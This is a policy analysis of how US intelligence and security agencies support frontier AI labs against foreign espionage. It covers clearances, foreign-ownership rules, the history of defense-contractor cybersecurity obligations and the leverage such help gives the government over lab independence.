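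The last item is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military. The NSA offers those companies free services, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites and scans of their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. It could extend these to a lab fairly easily, because its AI Security Center is part of the same Collaboration Center that serves contractors. The center's web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, uses the administration's new term for AI. It describes the center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, so it isn't clear that a lab that sells nothing to the military would be covered.

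Contractors that receive this support also take on duties. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency carried out more than 4,600 reviews of contractors with access to classified information in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations. Section 4(c) offers labs similar support but does not mention inspections.

### What the labs are actually getting

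The 120 days ran out on October 3, 2026. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) and Lotz both report the NSA's December 8 statement about working with the labs, but neither names a partner or gives any terms. There is no public list of partners, and no public record of how many briefings the agencies have given or whether they have vetted anyone for a lab.

The NSA was apparently responding to reports that it had been slowing the labs down. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, had reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the agency's request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that officials and labs had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Intelligence officials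 feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

The labs and the NSA have a working relationship, and some of it concerns foreign theft. It is unclear whether any of it counts as a partnership under section 4(c). The best-documented part is something the NSA asked the labs to do, and much less is known about what it has given them.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since foreign intelligence services would like to know which labs the NSA protects and how. Trump also called for a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, and it may contain relevant terms. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the help is any good, and some recipients have doubts. DiMolfetta reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (2026) that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against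 spies, while some executives call the assistance "often one-sided".

The trouble is easier to see in a particular case. The two that follow are invented, but they use existing American law and practice.

### When an agency learns that an employee is being recruited

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign intelligence officer discusses an engineer at a lab in San Francisco. The officer has posed as a consultant and paid the engineer for two harmless reports on the AI market. The officer plans to ask about training methods next.

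At this point only a few cleared officials know about the lead. If the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident, the NSA normally hides the name in its reports, and other officials have to justify a request to see it. Someone on a temporary work visa doesn't have that protection, which matters in an industry with so many foreign staff. The NSA passes the lead to the FBI.

The FBI can watch the engineer, warn the engineer or warn the lab. It probably can't arrest anyone, because writing a market report for a consultant is not normally a crime. It may also say nothing. A 2015 intelligence directive requires agencies to warn people threatened with death, serious injury or kidnapping, but it doesn't cover threats to a company's secrets.

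Politics may also affect the decision. Revell reports in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that US officials had the suspected Chinese asset in the Nvidia affair under surveillance when she met Huang several times. President Trump reportedly chose to do nothing in response, Shanklin writes in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* (2026). If these reports are right, having the information wasn't enough to make the government act.

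If the FBI decides to give the lab a classified warning, it can tell only someone who has a clearance and needs to know. Even a head of security who spent 20 years in the FBI may not have an active clearance, because it becomes inactive when its holder leaves the job that required it. The government can sponsor a new one, as the Department of Homeland Security does for some people at companies that run critical infrastructure. The cleared person would still usually have to read the report in a government building, because the lab has no approved place to store it. They also couldn't repeat its contents to a chief executive who doesn't have a clearance.

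Agencies usually get around this by removing whatever would reveal the source and sharing the rest. The FBI might tell a lab that a certain consultancy is a front for a foreign service, or suggest that the lab look at one engineer's outside work. The lab can then act, but it doesn't know how strong the evidence is. The tip could be based on an intercepted plan or on a rumor from an informant with a grudge.

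Even with only a vague warning, the lab can lawfully review activity on its own systems, limit the engineer's access, ask about outside income and enforce its rules on paid consulting. In California it can also dismiss most employees without giving a reason. It can't single out the engineer for being Chinese or Saudi, because federal and state laws forbid discrimination by national origin. Nor can it secretly record the engineer's private conversations in California, where everyone in the conversation must consent. Federal law also bars most private employers from demanding a lie-detector test, with limited exceptions.

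The hardest part is deciding what to tell the engineer, who may have no idea that the consultant is a spy. An early warning would often solve the problem, because an honest person would stop replying and report the contact. The FBI can give this warning itself, in what it calls a defensive briefing. But if the engineer isn't honest, a warning may alert the foreign officer, so when the FBI is unsure, it may ask the lab to keep quiet and leave the engineer in place. The lab can refuse, but it knows it will need the FBI's help again.

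Suppose the lab dismisses the engineer instead, acting on a warning based on classified evidence, and the engineer sues for discrimination. Only the government can invoke or waive the privilege that keeps state secrets out of court, so the lab may be unable to present its best defense. A judge might throw out the suit for that reason, which would protect the lab but leave an innocent engineer with no way to answer the accusation. People who lose a security clearance normally get a statement of reasons and a chance to respond, but an employee at a private lab has no such right unless the lab creates one.

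### When a lab finds something and calls the FBI

In the second case, a lab's monitoring software flags a researcher who has copied a large amount of training code to a private account. At first only the lab knows. Its security staff tell the company's lawyers and perhaps the personnel department, and try to keep the group small in case someone in it is a friend of the researcher. They can examine the lab's computers and accounts, but breaking into the researcher's private account would be a crime.

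A company that does no classified work generally has no duty to report a suspected spy. (Contractors with access to classified information do.) The lab therefore has to decide whether calling the FBI is worth it, and the reasons for hesitating are quite serious:

- An arrest makes the theft public. Customers may worry about their own data, and investors may sell.
- Investigators may discover the lab's own failings. If it let foreign staff see controlled technology without a license, for example, it may have broken export law.
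- A trial may require the lab to explain in some detail what the researcher took. Judges can seal evidence to protect trade secrets, but the lab loses some control over who sees them.

The risk of a lawsuit by the researcher is probably smaller. California law gives considerable protection to good-faith reports to the police, so a lab faces more legal risk from what it tells the researcher's colleagues or a future employer. A lab can't always stay silent, because companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, which gives a listed lab such as Anthropic a reason to call the government early.

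A lab can easily contact the FBI, whose field offices have staff who deal with companies. It can hand over logs from its own systems and describe what it suspects. The FBI will normally need a warrant to search the researcher's private account. The lab should be careful about taking instructions from agents at this stage. The constitutional limits on government searches don't apply when a company searches for its own reasons, but if agents direct the search, a court may treat the company as acting for the government and exclude what it found.

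Information then moves mostly from the lab to the FBI. The FBI may learn within a week that the researcher has been meeting a foreign diplomat, but be unable to tell the lab. The diplomat's name may be classified, and secrecy rules cover whatever prosecutors present to a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. Meanwhile, the lab has to decide whether the researcher should keep working on its next model. This is probably partly why executives call the help one-sided, although investigators have good reasons not to tell a company everything, such as the risk that the leak could involve someone senior.

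OpenAI's handling of the hidden recorder shows that the arrangement can work, but in that case investigators had a physical object, camera footage and a suspect with a flight booked. A more typical case involves a researcher who has copied some code and has an innocent explanation. The FBI may investigate for months and never bring charges, and it may not tell the lab what it concluded, which leaves the lab with an employee it no longer trusts and no proof.

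The two cases need different remedies. In the first, the government has the information, so the lab needs a few cleared people and a secure place to talk. In the second, the lab has the information and worries about what will happen if it shares it. More clearances wouldn't help much with that, but a standing agreement could, if it set out in advance who calls whom, what the FBI will tell the lab and who decides on the employee's access. Section 4(c) leaves room for such an agreement, but the FBI would have to be part of it.

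### What the White House accord asks

The other recent instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. It mostly covers what the companies do themselves. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

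An internal control is a company's check on its own conduct, such as requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action. Depending on what the standards say, such controls could protect against a disloyal employee as well as a government briefing would, and they don't require anyone to hold a clearance. They might also catch a thief with no proven foreign handler, like Linwei Ding.

The accord is voluntary, like section 4(c), but its public deadline and outside auditor make it harder for a company to ignore unnoticed. The intelligence agencies are also close to this effort. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the task force on AI, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. Clayton is also one of the four officials directed under section 4(c) to offer labs help, so he is now involved in both protecting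 the companies and setting expectations for them.

### Proposals to extend the help

Many people in the field think governments currently offer the labs too little. At a House intelligence committee hearing in July 2026, former officials said that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

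Feith has the most developed proposal, which he calls a graduated partnership. He argues that a start-up can become strategically important within months, when a prototype suddenly works, and that the US government has no systematic way of noticing when a company crosses this "counterintelligence threshold". He wants the intelligence agencies, with the FBI and several departments, to identify companies as they cross it and offer them threat intelligence, a named contact, voluntary security assessments, advice on insider threats and help with foreign investors. Companies would take on stronger obligations later, if they received classified information, sensitive contracts or other access to the government.

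A named contact would fix a weakness in both of the cases above, since a founder who gets a strange approach often doesn't know whom to call. Grading the obligations is also sensible in principle, because a company with 12 employees can't run a defense contractor's security program. But the most valuable threat intelligence is often classified, so a company could face the stronger obligations as soon as it accepted the help it most needed. How often this happened would depend largely on whether agencies could share unclassified versions.

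Frontier labs crossed any such threshold long ago, and Feith proposes a lasting security "compact" for them. The government would supply classified threat intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and coordinate quickly after an incident. In return, labs would meet "serious standards" for monitoring, incident response, supplier security and the access of their most trusted staff. He also wants counterintelligence built into any federal framework for frontier AI. His proposal goes well beyond section 4(c), under which labs receive help without taking on any obligations in return. It may well protect labs better, but it would be hard to keep calling the compact voluntary if a federal framework included it.

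Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations what the field should do first, and arrived at a similar list. Their paper calls for the government to share classified threat intelligence with labs and to pay for security measures that no company could justify commercially. It also calls for dedicated channels for reporting incidents, and for personnel vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, since ordinary clearance checks are meant to decide who may see the government's secrets rather than a private lab's.

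The experts ranked sharing information and incident reports second in importance, and partnerships between government and labs sixth. Vetting is not among their ten most important areas, though it gets a lot of attention in the debate about spies. They ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, which seems right judging by the two cases, where much of the trouble comes from people working out during a crisis what they are allowed to tell each other.

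### Britain's advisory model

Britain relies more on advice that any company can use. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, advises organizations on physical and personnel security. In 2023 it replaced a body that had concentrated on critical infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, covers computers and networks. Both matter to the frontier labs because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

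Together they publish *Secure Innovation*, guidance for technology start-ups and their investors. Its five principles are to know the threats and to secure your environment, products, partnerships and growth. The guidance is deliberately basic. It recommends that a company make someone at board level responsible for security, identify its most important assets, and check who it is dealing with before sharing those assets. In October 2023 the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined Britain in endorsing the five principles.

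Public advice avoids several of the problems in the American cases. Nobody needs a clearance to read it, and a company can follow it without telling the government anything about its staff or models. It also costs little to extend to small firms, which Feith worries Washington will overlook. MI5 sometimes publicizes specific warnings too. In November 2025 it alerted members of Parliament to two LinkedIn profiles that it said Chinese intelligence was using to approach people. The alert gave them something to check without revealing how MI5 knew. A similar alert would help a lab's staff.

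But a lab can't learn from general advice that one of its own engineers is in trouble. MI5 would have to tell the company privately, and it would face much the same choice as the FBI between protecting a source and giving a warning that the company can use. A firm faces no penalty for ignoring *Secure Innovation*, but the British system does have binding rules on ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act, buyers of certain stakes in companies working on AI must notify the government, which can block the deal.

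## How protection of defense contractors became obligation

American defense contractors have had security help from the state for much longer than any AI lab, and nearly all of them now have security duties in return. Companies that handle classified information had these duties from the day they joined the government's program for protecting it. But for unclassified work, cooperation on cybersecurity began in 2007 as a voluntary exchange of warnings between the Pentagon and a small group of contractors. By 2013 the Pentagon was writing security duties into contracts, and in late 2025 it began requiring companies to assess their own security before they could win certain work.

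The cybersecurity history is the better guide to what could happen to the labs. But a lab might have to join the classified system to read the most useful warnings about spies, and joining would change who runs it.

### Getting a facility clearance

Companies that handle the government's classified information come under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in January 1993. Its rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon and for other agencies that have signed agreements with it.

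A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, which lets it hold classified contracts and information. The federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) requires a federal agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company. The company must also need the information to meet a legitimate government requirement. A lab that only wants to hear what the NSA knows about foreign recruiters may not qualify. It might if officials wrote the exchange into a formal agreement, since the rule covers agreements as well as contracts.

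Once the company has a sponsor, it sends DCSA its ownership records, and its senior managers undergo background investigations. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a job site for cleared workers, reports that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 of these applications a year and returns 67 percent as incomplete. The agency publishes no processing time, but a lab that applied after discovering a spy would probably get its clearance too late to help with that case.

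The people in three posts must hold clearances and, except in unusual circumstances, be US citizens. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility, the facility security officer supervises security measures, and a senior official runs the insider-risk program. One person may hold more than one of these posts. In a lab, the senior management official would usually be the chief executive, who can't delegate accountability for the facility. A lab whose chief executive is not a US citizen would therefore struggle to get a clearance without putting someone else in charge of the classified work.

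Other directors and executives can either get clearances or be excluded from classified information. To exclude them, the board must resolve that they don't need the information and can't adversely affect the company's classified work. The company can then win classified contracts even if several of its directors are uncleared and can't read about some of the work they oversee.

### What a cleared company owes

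A cleared company loses much of its discretion over whether to report suspected spies. An ordinary lab that catches a researcher copying code can consider the publicity before deciding whether to call the FBI. Part 117 in the eCFR requires a cleared contractor to promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations. The requirement is not limited to classified material, so a cleared lab would probably have to report a suspected theft of its own training code for a foreign intelligence service.

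The contractor must also tell DCSA about adverse information on its cleared employees, changes in their citizenship, and any contact suggesting that a foreign service may be targeting one of them. If an employee no longer wants access to classified information, the contractor must report that and the reason. It may not pass on rumor, and it can't be liable for defamation over reports that the rules require.

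Government investigators can ask for personnel files and interview employees privately during working hours. DCSA holds recurring security reviews, sometimes without notice, and can examine employees and all areas under the company's control. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior management official certifies the result in writing. A company that fails to protect classified information can lose its clearance. A company may ask to give up its clearance, but it must then return or dispose of the classified material and stop work that requires the clearance.

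Insider-risk programs came later. President Barack Obama ordered agencies to set them up in 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave classified files to WikiLeaks. The Pentagon extended the requirement to contractors in 2016, three years after Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, leaked NSA documents. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) then added the federal standards for these programs to the directive that governs the whole industrial security system.

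The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) also strengthened the rules' legal force by turning what had been a manual into a federal regulation. It took effect in February 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply, according to Jones's *NISPOM in 2026*. Companies had entered the system by choice, but short of leaving, they had little say over how its demands grew.

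### Foreign owners and the board

A company can also fail to get a clearance because of foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the rules, a company has this problem when a foreign interest could direct its affairs in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. A foreign interest can be a foreign government, a foreign company or any person who isn't a US citizen or national, so a co-founder with a green card counts. The influence can come through shares, contracts, loans or a right to appoint directors.

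The remedy depends mostly on how much control the foreign owner has. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the main ones:

| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't appoint a director (example: a British investor with 10 percent) | No change | Its shares and ordinary rights, without access to classified information |
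| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but doesn't control the company (example: a Danish company with 25 percent) | The owner's representative and at least one cleared American outside director | A voice in business decisions, without access to classified information |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Three cleared outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two uncleared representatives of the owner | A voice in business decisions, without a majority or unauthorized access to classified or export-controlled information |
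| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Three cleared Americans who cast the owner's votes and elect any other directors | Approval over major asset sales, mergers, pledges of assets or stock, dissolution and bankruptcy |

A voting trust works almost exactly like a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. Under both, the people who take over the votes must have had no previous involvement with the company or the owner.

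The choice also affects what information the company may see. Under a special security agreement, the company may need an official finding that its access to top secret and other especially sensitive information serves the national interest. A proxy agreement has no such requirement, so an owner who wants the company to do the most secret work has a reason to give up more control.

The board must set up a permanent government security committee of cleared directors, except under a simple board resolution. The facility security officer advises the committee, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. If a lab accepted one of these agreements, part of its board would be in direct contact with the government.

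These rules may soon reach companies that never touch classified information. In May, the Pentagon proposed requiring companies to disclose their foreign ties when they bid for most contracts worth more than $5 million, and to fix any risk it identifies within 90 days (Federal Register, 2026). It estimated that 37,740 companies could be affected, 57 percent of them small businesses. The estimate is rough because the Pentagon multiplied the 3,774 companies that win such contracts by assumed numbers of bidders and subcontractors. Pillsbury, a law firm, estimates that about 2,000 companies a year are now reviewed.

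The proposal exempts commercial products and services, which could cover much of what a lab sells. But a senior official whom the Pentagon has yet to name could cancel the exemption for a contract that poses a risk to national security. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal gives little detail on how the official would decide. A Senate bill would also lower the threshold to $500,000.

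### A lab with a large foreign investor

A hypothetical AI lab, incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, has seven directors. A Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund owns 20 percent of the lab and appoints one director. The chief executive is American, and the chief scientist, who also sits on the board, is a French citizen with a green card. A Pentagon office wants the lab to adapt its model to analyze classified intelligence and agrees to sponsor the lab for a facility clearance.

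The lab first files a form listing its foreign interests, including the fund's stake. Because the fund can appoint a director but can't control the company, DCSA would probably propose a security control agreement. DCSA might ask for more, since it must also consider whether a foreign government owns the fund and whether that government has a record of spying on the United States.

The board then needs an American outside director with a security clearance and no previous ties to the lab or the fund, so it must add an eighth seat or replace someone. This director and the chief executive could form the government security committee. The fund's director would still discuss budgets and product plans but couldn't attend when the committee discussed classified work.

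The chief scientist is a harder case. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access to classified information, but the board would usually exclude him from it instead. To do so, it would have to declare that his position doesn't enable him to harm the lab's policies or practices on classified contracts, which is awkward because he designs the model.

If the fund's home country also supplied a third of the lab's revenue through a contract for a national AI service, DCSA could ask the lab to change the contract or depend less on foreign income. If the fund later bought a controlling stake, it would have to choose between holding a minority of board seats and giving up its votes under a proxy agreement. It might accept a proxy agreement if it had invested for a financial return, but probably not if it wanted early access to the lab's technology.

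The lab would also need DCSA to approve a plan that uses badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-citizen employees and visitors away from restricted material. Another plan would show which networks the lab shares with the fund. A lab with many foreign researchers would find it far easier to put the classified project in its own building with a small cleared staff.

The lab could go further and put the project in a separate company. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, says some businesses create subsidiaries solely for government work. DCSA considers a parent and its subsidiary separately, although it can require the parent to get a clearance as well. This arrangement might keep the lab's ordinary board and most of its staff outside the clearance system.

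But the lab's most valuable secrets would probably stay outside the program too. The program protects the government's classified information and counts only people with clearances as insiders. The main copies of the model weights might be on the parent company's commercial servers, where hundreds of uncleared engineers work on them. A clearance could help the lab receive classified warnings about those engineers, but the program's security rules wouldn't cover the weights just because a foreign service wanted them.

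### From shared warnings to certification

In the mid-2000s, intruders whom American officials linked to China were copying unclassified files from defense companies. The Pentagon often didn't know what the intruders had taken, and contractors didn't know what the intelligence agencies had learned about them. In 2007 the Pentagon began sharing threat information with a small group of large contractors. Members received classified and unclassified warnings, and reported intrusions to a Pentagon center that removed the companies' names before sharing what it had learned.

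The pressure grew in 2009, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied data on the F-35 fighter. Only about three dozen companies were taking part in the program when the Pentagon opened it to cleared contractors generally in 2012. The program helped its members, but attackers could target any of the thousands of other companies in the defense industrial base.

Congress made reporting compulsory in January 2013, at first only for cleared contractors. They had to report successful intrusions into networks holding Pentagon information and give military investigators access to equipment needed for forensic analysis. The Pentagon had been drafting a broader requirement since 2010, and it put one into contracts in November 2013.

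Defense contractors must protect certain unclassified information under clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to federal buying rules. The clause at first covered certain technical information and required contractors to secure their systems and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In August 2015, weeks after the government disclosed the theft of background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, the Pentagon expanded the clause to more kinds of data. It gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements.

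The Pentagon estimated in 2015 that the expanded clause could affect about 10,000 contractors. But the duties pass from a contractor to any subcontractor that handles the same data, so a company making one part for a missile could have to meet the same standard as the company building the missile. By 2024 the Pentagon expected about 80,000 companies to need this level of protection.

Enforcement was weak because contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. They could say they complied while still working through a list of missing protections. In 2018 *The Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of sensitive material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network. The following year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently using basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor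 authentication.

The Pentagon responded in 2019 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors follow existing rules. Companies with basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet 110, and a smaller group working on the most important programs must meet more. According to Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation*, the first phase began on November 10, 2025, after years of revision, with self-assessments and formal statements of compliance.

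Certification by an outside assessor was supposed to become the default requirement for many contracts a year later, according to Clark Hill's *DoW Suspends the Nov 10, 2026 CMMC Phase 2 Deadline* (2026). In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon expected nearly 77,000 companies to need a certificate eventually and estimated that it would cost a small company roughly $105,000 every three years. The estimate excluded the security measures themselves because contractors were already supposed to have them. A small company that had never installed them would pay much more.

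There were also too few assessors. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* (2026) counted about 97 authorized assessment organizations for more than 80,000 companies, or over 800 companies each. Continuum sells compliance services and has an interest in making the deadline sound alarming, but Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) also names a shortage of assessors as a reason small contractors were leaving.

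On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. Its own research suggested that the requirements would drive many companies out of defense work when the military needed them, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. In September, SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that a task force had received over 1,100 responses from industry, more than half of which supported the pause. By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

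Contractors got relief from outside certification but must still perform the duties it was meant to check. Alspach (2026) notes in *CMMC* that the first phase and the existing rules for protecting data remain in force. The Pentagon can still require self-assessments and conduct its own evaluations. So the government can reverse the move toward obligation, at least in part, when enforcement makes it lose suppliers it needs.

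### Why labs are a different case

Contractors accepted these duties because the Pentagon could refuse to buy from a company that wouldn't comply, and it was the main customer for many of them. The Pentagon was also protecting its own information, including weapon designs and plans it had given contractors or paid them to produce. Few people would dispute that an owner can set conditions for how others look after its property.

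A frontier lab owns its weights and training methods, and sells mainly to the public and to other businesses. It may want government contracts for money or prestige, but it can survive without them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a large sum for most suppliers but a small part of what the largest AI companies earn or raise. A security requirement attached to such a contract would also tend to cover the government's data and the systems that hold it, leaving much of the lab uncovered.

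The Pentagon's cybersecurity Clause 7012 doesn't apply to purchases that consist only of commercial off-the-shelf items, and CMMC has a similar exception. A lab that sold the military the same chatbot it sells everyone else could often avoid both, though one that built a custom system and stored sensitive military data probably couldn't. To protect a lab's own secrets across the whole company, the government would need to persuade the lab, pass a law or use other pressure, such as export controls.

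The government needs to check far fewer AI labs than defense contractors. Six companies agreed to the White House deadline for outside auditors, while CMMC would have required tens of thousands of certificates. Inspecting six companies closely is at least practical, but it would be hard to find people who can judge whether a lab could resist a leading intelligence service. That judgment is much harder than checking a subcontractor against a standard list.

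The government is also less able to punish a lab by refusing to do business with it. The Pentagon could replace many small suppliers, but it still paused certification when it thought too many of them would leave. If only three or four companies could supply the AI it wanted, excluding one over poor security would hurt the government as well.

### Help that stayed voluntary

The clearest counterexamples are the information-sharing centers that many industries have. In 1998, President Bill Clinton encouraged companies that run critical infrastructure to set them up, and the financial industry opened one the following year. Companies still choose whether to join. Banks must follow security rules, but those come from financial regulators and apply whether or not a bank belongs to the center.

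The North American Electric Reliability Corporation enforces security standards for the power grid and also runs the electricity industry's information-sharing center. It separates the center from its enforcement staff so that a utility can ask for help with an attack without giving evidence to the people who might penalize it. A lab would have good reason to ask the NSA for a similar separation, because the NSA offers help and also decides which models count as covered frontier models.

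The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies stronger protection. It barred agencies from requiring a company to share threat information, and from withholding their own threat information or a federal contract because the company refused to share. Congress could still create reporting duties in other laws, but agencies couldn't use the threat information they provided under this act to impose one.

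These centers share mostly unclassified information, which is easier to give without conditions. The Department of Homeland Security also has a program for sharing classified cybersecurity information with private infrastructure companies. The department does most of the work of a facility security officer. A company's approval for the program is separate from a facility clearance and doesn't allow the company to store classified documents. Participants still have to follow security rules and cooperate with the department's officials.

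This program seems a better starting point for labs than the defense contractor system. A few people at each lab could read warnings in a government building without the lab restructuring its board or taking a classified contract. The department would have to accept labs as critical infrastructure partners. Because the program concentrates on cybersecurity, officials would probably also need to broaden it to cover human spies. Neither change would require the government to supervise everyone who works on a model.

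The Pentagon's original sharing program is still voluntary. Around a thousand companies had joined by 2024, when the Pentagon opened the program to many contractors without facility clearances. Obligations developed alongside it as officials learned how many companies were losing data, how little some of them reported and how poorly they protected themselves. Companies that declined the program's warnings could still have to report incidents to the Pentagon.

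Pipeline regulation followed much the same course, only faster. For years the Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary security guidelines. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel supply line to the East Coast, and within about three weeks the agency had ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. That July it added requirements for protecting their systems. The agency already had the legal power to issue such orders, and the fuel shortages gave it a reason to use that power.

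Labs' first obligation will therefore most likely be a duty to report serious thefts and intrusions. Reporting costs less than rebuilding a security system, and officials need to know how often voluntary protection fails before they can judge whether it works. Demands for outside checks could follow if the reports showed repeated failures. Gekker and colleagues already list ways to audit AI companies' security among their ten most important projects.

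A publicly known theft of model weights could make all of this happen much faster. The contractor precedent suggests that labs would then get little credit for earlier cooperation, since the large companies that joined the Pentagon's program in 2007 later came under the same clause as other contractors. Labs that want threat information to stay free of conditions would do better to seek a legal guarantee like the one in the 2015 law than to rely on the word "willing" in a presidential memorandum.

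## How state protection affects a lab's independence

A lab that accepts help from an intelligence agency doesn't automatically lose control of its own decisions. The government gains power over what the lab trains, releases and refuses to do when four conditions hold together:

- The help is valuable to the lab.
- The lab can't get it elsewhere.
- The government can withdraw it.
- The government wants something else from the lab.

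The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. By this account, a lab depends more on state protection the more it values that protection and the fewer alternatives it has. Officials can use this dependence to bargain only if they are free to stop helping and want something in return. An agency with a legal duty to warn a lab can't threaten to withhold warnings, and an agency that only wants the lab's secrets to be safe has nothing to ask for.

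Dependence can also run the other way. If the military can't easily replace a lab's model, the lab has some power over the military.

### Which kinds of help give leverage

| Help | When it is most valuable | Other sources | How the government could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | When it names a recruiter or a front company | Security firms sell some, but not intercepted messages | An agency stops calling |
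| Personnel vetting | For the few people who can reach the weights | Commercial checks, without intelligence files | Officials delay an answer or give none |
| Investigation | After a theft | Private investigators and lawsuits, without search warrants or arrests | Agents or prosecutors give the case low priority |
| Site security | At sites meant to resist a state | Contractors can build most of it | Officials stop advising, but the walls stay up |

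Threat intelligence seems the easiest form of protection to withdraw, because agencies generally have no duty to share it and nobody outside would notice if they stopped. But withdrawing it is a poor way to pressure a lab, because a lab that hears nothing can't tell whether an agency is punishing it or has no news. An official would have to make the threat explicitly, and someone might repeat it. Withholding a serious warning would also hurt the United States if a foreign service then stole the lab's model weights. Officials could more plausibly delay routine briefings or leave out details.

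How much leverage the government gains from vetting a lab's staff depends on how the lab uses the results. A lab that treats a government check as one piece of evidence can hire without it. If the lab requires government approval for everyone who works on its largest model, slow processing in Washington can delay the project even if no one is refused.

Only the government can obtain a search warrant, so a lab can't buy a private substitute for an FBI investigation. Threatening to withhold one gives the government limited leverage, however, because the FBI has its own reasons to pursue foreign spies, and dropping a good case to punish the victim would be hard to explain to the agents working on it. Help with site security gives the government the least leverage, since a lab would keep most of what it had built if the help ended. The exception is a room for classified work, which needs continuing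 government approval.

Whatever help it gives a lab, the government wants models for the military, early access to new systems and, according to the reports about cryptography, a pause in some research. The risk to the lab's independence is greatest when the same officials provide the help and make the demands, as at the NSA. Britain's published security advice gives officials almost no leverage over labs, because they can't withdraw advice that is already public.

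### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict between a frontier lab and the American state involves Anthropic, which had been a supplier in good standing. Anthropic had courted national-security officials more aggressively than its rivals, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and DCSA had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order is the fullest account of the negotiations.

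Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

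On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

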